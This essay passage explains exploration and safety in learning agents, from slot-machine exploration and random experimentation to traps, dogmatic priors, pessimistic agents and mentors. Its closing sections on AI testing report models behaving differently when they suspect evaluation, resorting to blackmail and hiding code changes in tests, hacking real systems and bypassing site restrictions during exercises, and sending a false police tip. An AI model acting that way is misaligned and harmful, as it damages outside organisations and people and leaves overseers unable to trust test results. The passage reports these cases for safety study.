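The cost is small but never ends. If the new machine is the bad kind, each test loses 20 cents on average, or $2,000 per million plays. The learner can reduce this loss by exploring less over time. If it explores with probability 1/t on play t, it will make only about 14 tests in the first million plays and lose about $3. The number of tests still grows without limit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does.

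A learner that discounts the future has no reason to accept even this bargain. If it values a dollar next round at 90 cents now, then by the calculation above it should stop once losses outnumber wins by two, because any later test would make it worse off by its own standards. Exploring for ever is still a good rule for someone who wants the truth, or who designs a learner for others to use over many years.

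Random exploration also stops being a practical remedy when there are too many options. Twenty on/off switches have about a million possible settings. A learner that picks a setting at random in 1% of its trials will try any particular setting about once in 105 million trials, or once in 200 years at one trial a minute. If a dial with a continuous range replaces one of the switches, the learner can't try every position even once, so it must assume that nearby positions have similar effects. The guarantee then depends on that assumption as well as on exploring.

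Old test results become unreliable when the world changes. Suppose the new machine has a 1% chance of switching between good and bad on each play. A learner that tests it once every 100 plays usually relies on a result that is many plays old. Even if it knows that the machine was good 100 plays ago, the chance that the machine is good now is only 57%. A learner that explores less and less will do even worse, because its tests eventually become so far apart that each result stops being useful long before the next test.

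*On incomplete learning and certainty-equivalence control* proves that a learner may escape a wrong estimate if the true value drifts away from it at the right rate, but a learner can't count on the world to drift this way. The paper also considers another remedy, which is to deliberately limit how much of the past the learner uses.

All of this assumes that a failed test costs only a little money. If a test might do permanent harm, the rule "explore for ever" can be dangerous.

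### Choosing experiments at random

Scientists also choose which tests to run, and they usually let their theories guide the choice. They may look for results that support a theory, try to refute it, or design an experiment on which two theories disagree. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman used computer simulations to test whether choosing experiments this way is a good idea.

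Groups of simulated scientists explored artificial worlds in which each observation had 20 or 100 measurable properties and fell into one of two, ten or 30 clusters. To run an experiment, a scientist set one property and recorded others. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network trained to compress and reconstruct the observations. The scientists could share data or theories. Some groups chose experiments at random. Others looked near earlier observations that their theory explained well (confirmation) or badly (falsification), or on which two theories conflicted. Still others sought observations as different as possible from earlier ones.

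The researchers scored each theory on the data the group had collected and again on a fresh sample from the whole world. In 9,060 simulations, the strategies ranked in nearly opposite orders on the two scores. Scientists who sought confirmation had the theories that fitted their own data best and the world worst. Those who experimented at random had the best theories of the world, though these seemed to be among the least successful on the scientists' own data. Seeking falsification or disagreement produced better theories of the world than seeking confirmation, but clearly worse ones than experimenting at random.

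Dubova and colleagues explain that this happened because theory-guided scientists collected observations that resembled one another, which were easier to explain. These scientists also chose 10% of their experiments at random, but that was not enough to correct the problem. The ranking of the strategies stayed the same even when every scientist began with up to 100 random observations.

Something similar seems to happen in real research. A reader of Jessica Hullman's *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?* (2022) recalled a dispute over whether Nash equilibrium predicts how people play games. Each side kept choosing games that supported its view, so others proposed testing Nash equilibrium on randomly selected games.

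Hullman finds random experiments appealing but doubts that anyone can do without theory. To choose experiments at random, a researcher has to define the possibilities, which already requires a view about what matters. She also wonders whether people would learn as well if they had no hunches for the results to refute. Dubova replied in the comments that perfect falsification is just as hard to achieve as perfect randomness. She added that all three researchers had expected falsification and crucial experiments to win, and had searched without success for conditions in which those strategies did.

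A reviewer in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, defended the traditional view. He argued that the space of possible experiments is vast, and that scientists who measure first and think of hypotheses later end up doing "random walk science".

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with Dubova as one of the team. They replaced the artificial worlds with four established models of human thinking, such as how people choose between gambles, and replaced the neural networks with a standard statistical model. Each simulated scientist ran 50 rounds of ten experiments. This is how often each strategy did better or worse than random choice:

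| Strategy | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek unfamiliar conditions | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Test where the theory is least certain | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Test where two theories disagree | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Try to refute the theory | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Falsification performed best for choices between gambles, though its error was only about 2% lower. So the best strategy depends on what one is studying, but random choice was hard to beat.

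The reason is less clear. Musslick and colleagues credit the greater variety of results from random experiments, and cite a correlation of 0.51 between variety and error. But that correlation is positive, so runs with more varied results had larger errors. The correlation probably reflects a confounder, because the model of gambling produced both the most varied results and the largest errors. Testing where the theory was least certain also gave much less varied results than random choice, yet did about as well in three cases out of four. The researchers' maps of the experiments selected under each strategy are better evidence that some strategies covered too narrow a region.

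The scoring method in both studies may explain part of the result. The theories were too simple to fit everything, so the best fit depended on where the data came from. Random experiments covered the possibilities in roughly the same proportions as the scoring, which gave them an advantage they would lose if a few unusual cases mattered most.

Dubova and colleagues do not advise individual scientists to avoid theory-guided experiments in every case, because these may be easier or faster to run, or easier to publish. Another reason for caution is that the scientists in both studies lacked the kind of insight that makes a well-designed experiment efficient, such as GPT-6 Astra's idea of making two red balls collide. If a bell needs all 20 switches on to ring, random settings would take about a million trials on average to ring it, but someone who suspected the rule could test it in one.

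## Actions that cannot be undone

When a test can cause permanent loss, an agent may never get to use what it learned. Someone who eats a wild mushroom to find out whether it is safe may die, whereas a wrong guess about a bell with 20 switches only means running another trial.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent is in a room with two identical doors and must go through one of them. One door leads to a place where it will earn $1 a day for ever, and the other to a place where it will earn nothing for ever. There is no way back from either. The agent could be in either of two worlds, which differ only in which door is the good one:

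| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Left door | $1 a day | nothing |
| Right door | nothing | $1 a day |

The agent permanently loses everything if it goes left in world B or right in world A. If it goes left with probability p, its chance of this loss is 1 − p in world A and p in world B. One of these is always at least 50%, so no method has a better worst case than tossing a coin, which gives a 50% chance of loss in both worlds.

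Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. It supports a general argument about environments, where an environment is everything the agent deals with, including the rules for what it observes and earns after each action:

1. An agent guaranteed to do well in every environment would have to do well in both worlds.
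2. The worlds look the same until the agent has gone through a door, so it must choose in the same way in both.
3. However it chooses, it has at least a 50% chance of permanent loss in one of them.
4. So no agent can have such a guarantee.

A cleverer agent would do no better, because it too would get all its evidence after choosing. Letting the agent stay in the room and earn 10 cents a day doesn't help much either. It would be safe there, but it would earn 90 cents a day less than behind the good door, for ever.

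A learner choosing between two slot machines can always go back to the old machine after a bad play on the new one. Most learning theory similarly assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. A trap is a set of situations that an agent can enter but never leave. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that most methods with proven guarantees either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training, with a fresh start after each one. Plaut and colleagues describe a less obvious way to avoid the problem, which is to compare the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its current position. By that standard, an agent caught in a trap that offers no reward is performing perfectly, because no agent could earn anything there.

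### A fear that never meets any evidence

Real agents usually have some idea of what an action will do before they try it. A learner's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to different theories before it has any data. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a prior can make an agent expect such bad results from new actions that it never tries them, and so never finds out whether it was right.

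AIXI is an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It gives some weight to every environment that a computer program could describe, as in Solomonoff's method. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Each reward is between 0 and 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "always stay in the room". For any policy, Leike and Hutter construct a "dogmatic prior", which gives most of its weight to the theory that any departure from the policy brings zero reward for ever. Suppose the odds in favour of this theory are 10 to 1, and staying in the room gives a reward of 0.2 a day. If the theory is false, leaving might give as much as 1 a day, but the chance that it is false is only 1 in 11. The expected reward from leaving is therefore at most about 0.09 a day, so the agent stays.

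While the agent stays, nothing it sees can change these odds. The slot-machine player who gave up too early had tried the new machine and lost, but this agent never tries the alternative. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones. A dogmatic prior can make it keep following a policy that gets only every third digit right, though guessing would get half of them right.

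Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a prior is unnatural, but they found no good way to define a natural one. The prior depends on the choice of programming language, as it does in Solomonoff's method. In the example with 10-to-1 odds, switching to a language that produces the dogmatic prior lengthens the description of any ordinary theory by at most four bits. An agent that only predicts would soon see enough evidence to outweigh those four bits, but this agent never does.

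The dogmatic agent may also be right that leaving the room is fatal, in which case it would do better than a bolder one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to other classes of environment, so the problem is not limited to AIXI's very large set of theories.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that more exploration would cure the fear. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent regularly picks a theory at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. At odds of 10 to 1 in favour of the fear, the agent would ignore it about once in every 11 picks, and would soon learn whether leaving the room is fatal.

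### Why unlimited curiosity is fatal

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examine agents that explore enough to overcome any prior. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the maximum achievable from its current position. Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent must keep trying everything, including whatever might destroy it.

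Suppose the agent has pressed a red button 50 times without any benefit and decides never to press it again. Everything it has seen is consistent with an environment in which the first 50 presses do nothing and the 51st brings the highest possible reward for ever. In that environment, never pressing the button again would leave the agent short of the best possible result for ever. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to press the button a 51st time, and the same reasoning then applies to the 52nd.

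If each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 100 presses and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the number of presses grows.

The proof assumes that nothing the agent can do in its real environment leads to nearly perfect rewards for ever. An agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring without missing anything. The agent can also survive if its own destruction becomes inaccessible, which means roughly that it stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself with more than some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anything that can act freely in the real world can usually find some way to destroy itself. They prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the best possible reward only on average over time, such as those that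 use Thompson sampling.

The theorem depends on the probability being fixed. If the first press had a 1 in 4 chance of destroying the agent, the second 1 in 9, the third 1 in 16, and so on, the agent would have a 50% chance of surviving for ever. The theorem also gives no time limit, so "eventually" could mean a trillion years.

Most importantly, the theorem applies only to agents that refuse to rule out any environment in advance, and people rule out environments all the time. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. The theorem is a good reason to give up on asymptotic optimality as a goal, as Cohen and colleagues themselves conclude. They think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring when the risk seems too high. An agent that does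 so may survive, but it will never learn what some of its options would have done.

### Pessimism about untested actions

An agent can choose among untested actions better than chance only if something it already knows applies to them. Every method of careful exploration therefore assumes that the untested case resembles a tested one in some respect.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that lists its theories from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds some level β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result under those theories.

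Suppose staying in a room pays 0.5 a day, and the agent has three theories about what lies behind a door:

| Theory | Probability | Daily reward for going through |
|---|---|---|
| A great improvement | 60% | 0.9 |
| A small improvement | 30% | 0.6 |
| A trap | 10% | 0 |

Going through the door has an expected reward of 0.72, so an agent that maximises expected reward will go. A pessimist with β at 80% will also go, because its list has only two theories and the reward is still 0.6 under the worse one. With β at 95%, the list also includes the trap theory, so the pessimist stays where it is.

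With a suitable set of theories and a high enough β, such an agent will very probably never be the first to cause an event of a chosen class, so designers don't have to list the disasters they want to avoid. But the rule also covers good events. If nobody has ever cured a disease, the agent will probably not be the first to do so. The calculations are also intractable in general, and Cohen and Hutter cite experiments in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

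Pessimism protects the agent only if at least one theory on its list implies that the new action differs from the old ones. If the agent has gone through a hundred safe doors and every theory on its list implies that all doors are alike, it will go through the next door even if that door is a trap.

### Asking someone who knows

Because a pessimistic agent hardly explores, Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human expert, who sometimes chooses its actions. The agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often.

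Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, asked how much help an agent needs from a mentor. Learning theory usually aims to make the average loss per step small, but this is not enough if a single mistake can be fatal. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each day has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten years. So they require the agent's *total* risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero.

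They prove that in the worst case, an agent that doesn't keep asking for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the agent could have learned the mentor's policy had mistakes been harmless, the total extra risk and the rate of questions can both approach zero. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning high rewards.

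Both results depend on an assumption called local generalisation:

loss of safety from using advice given in situation x′ when in situation x ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

Suppose the situations are a car's speeds on a wet road, and L is 0.1 percentage points for each kilometre an hour. A driver has shown the agent how to brake at 50 kilometres an hour. If the agent brakes the same way at 60, its chance of avoiding a crash is at most one percentage point lower than if it had asked the driver again.

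The assumption fails if the agent measures distance by the wrong features. For example, two mushrooms can look almost identical even though only one is poisonous. More features help the agent tell situations apart but slow its learning. In the extended result, the bound on the total shortfall grows with the number of steps T roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features. Halving the average shortfall per step that the bound allows therefore takes 16 times as many steps with one feature, and about four million times as many with ten. An agent may learn faster than the bound, but this is not guaranteed.

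The mentor doesn't have to be an expert. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee, which hands more decisions to its mentor when it expects to learn more from doing so. In a simple simulated world that contained a trap, Mentee did better than both its weak mentor and agents that explored for themselves. But the mentor must avoid traps, and it is safer if she chooses the actions than if she only vetoes bad ones. A person may never think of a complicated, dangerous series of actions herself, yet fail to recognise the danger when an agent proposes it. A mentor also can't help with an action nobody has ever tried, unless she can judge it by others she knows.

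### Small steps and copies

Someone crossing a frozen lake can test the ice with a stick, then one foot, before putting her full weight on it. An agent can similarly restrict itself to actions that it can probably reverse or that lead to situations much like those it has already seen. But it will then never reach anything that requires an irreversible step.

An agent must also predict which steps are reversible before taking them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell describe a method that uses the order of events in past records. If whole eggs always come before broken ones, breaking an egg is probably irreversible. This inference is sensible, but it has the usual weakness of observational data, because perhaps nobody has yet tried the action that would reverse the change.

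Generalising from small trials also means assuming that large actions work like small ones. Ice that holds 40 kilograms may break under 80. In stratospheric cooling, a release small enough to be harmless is too small to show how the climate would respond to a large one.

The agent can instead test a copy, such as a simulated lake or a model aircraft, and destroy it as often as necessary. But the copy has to behave like the original. A simulation that leaves out a warm spring under the lake's ice will show a safe path where the real ice is too thin to cross. Plaut, Zhu and Russell doubt that laboratory training can be enough for very general agents, because these agents will inevitably meet unfamiliar situations once people use them.

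### Testing an AI system without room for mistakes

AI developers have the advantage that they can copy a model exactly, but they can't recreate every situation in which people will use it. Suppose they want to know what a model would do if it controlled a country's power grid and nobody was watching. They could find out by giving it the grid, but if it caused a disaster, they couldn't undo it and try again with a better model.

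In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes" and considers it the most fundamental problem in controlling AI systems' motivations. Developers need a model to reject catastrophic options in situations that are too dangerous to create for a test. They have to infer how it would behave there from its behaviour in safer situations, and a mistake in that inference may be impossible to undo.

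If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests drawn at random from the situations that matter, developers can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.03% of those situations. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million situations, which is far too many if each could be a catastrophe. In practice, the tests are not a random sample, because developers deliberately leave out the most dangerous situations.

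The model may always behave well, or it may behave well only when it might be under test. Both theories fit the perfect record, as with "green" and "grue". The research plan *Generalization and caution agenda* treats the move from supervised to unsupervised use as a distribution shift and asks whether good behaviour will generalise across it.

Even so, there is a reasonable case that safe tests are good evidence. Carlsmith makes part of it in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025). Image-recognition systems evidently don't see as we do, since some altered pictures fool them but would not fool a person. Yet they can be reliable enough for practical use, even on pictures unlike those they learned from. Carlsmith thinks the same might be true of AI systems whose motivations are unlike ours. And a model that can't tell a test from real use can't base its behaviour on which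 one it is in.

Some models can tell, at least some of the time, when they are being tested. According to a news report by Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was under evaluation and generally behaved more safely when it suspected that it was. Anthropic described the effect as moderate and did not think it had hidden important problems, because the company had also improved its tests, examined the model's internal workings and watched its behaviour in pilot use. These checks are valuable because they don't all fail if the model recognises a test. But models are still too opaque for anyone to read their motives reliably.

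The record of fixing known problems is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Pilot risk report* (2025) argued that its models of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog cited substantial progress on earlier tests in which models had resorted to blackmail, but it also described new kinds of failure, such as altering records and hiding a change to a program's code. The progress shows that developers can correct a fault once a test has exposed it, but the new failures are a reason to doubt that passing the old tests is good evidence of how models will behave in situations those tests didn't cover.

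### When a test reaches the real world

In 2026 several tests of AI models turned out to be less contained than intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in hacking exercises and had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected to the open internet.

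Believing that the systems were simulated may not be the only reason the models attacked real ones. Researchers tested this on only one incident, editing its record to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also noted that the models kept to the exercise, never tried to hide their actions, and in some cases tried to stop.

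*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other incidents as serious as those four, a rate of fewer than one in 100 million. But it also reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual safeguards off, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the search covered many kinds of task and counted only severe cases, but they show that a single failure rate means little unless one knows which situations it covers.

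In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the effects were minimal and that it considered these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents. It notified each agency and briefed the White House.

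IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and left the name and contact fields empty. The harm appears to have been small, but the tip was a real action as well as a test result, and an evaluator can't unsend it by deleting the test record.

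Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This was a sensible precaution because it prevents a model from sending false tips through real websites during tests, but it also makes the tests less like ordinary use of Claude. Developers now have to predict what a model will do on real websites partly from its behaviour on imitations, and a model that notices the difference may behave differently.
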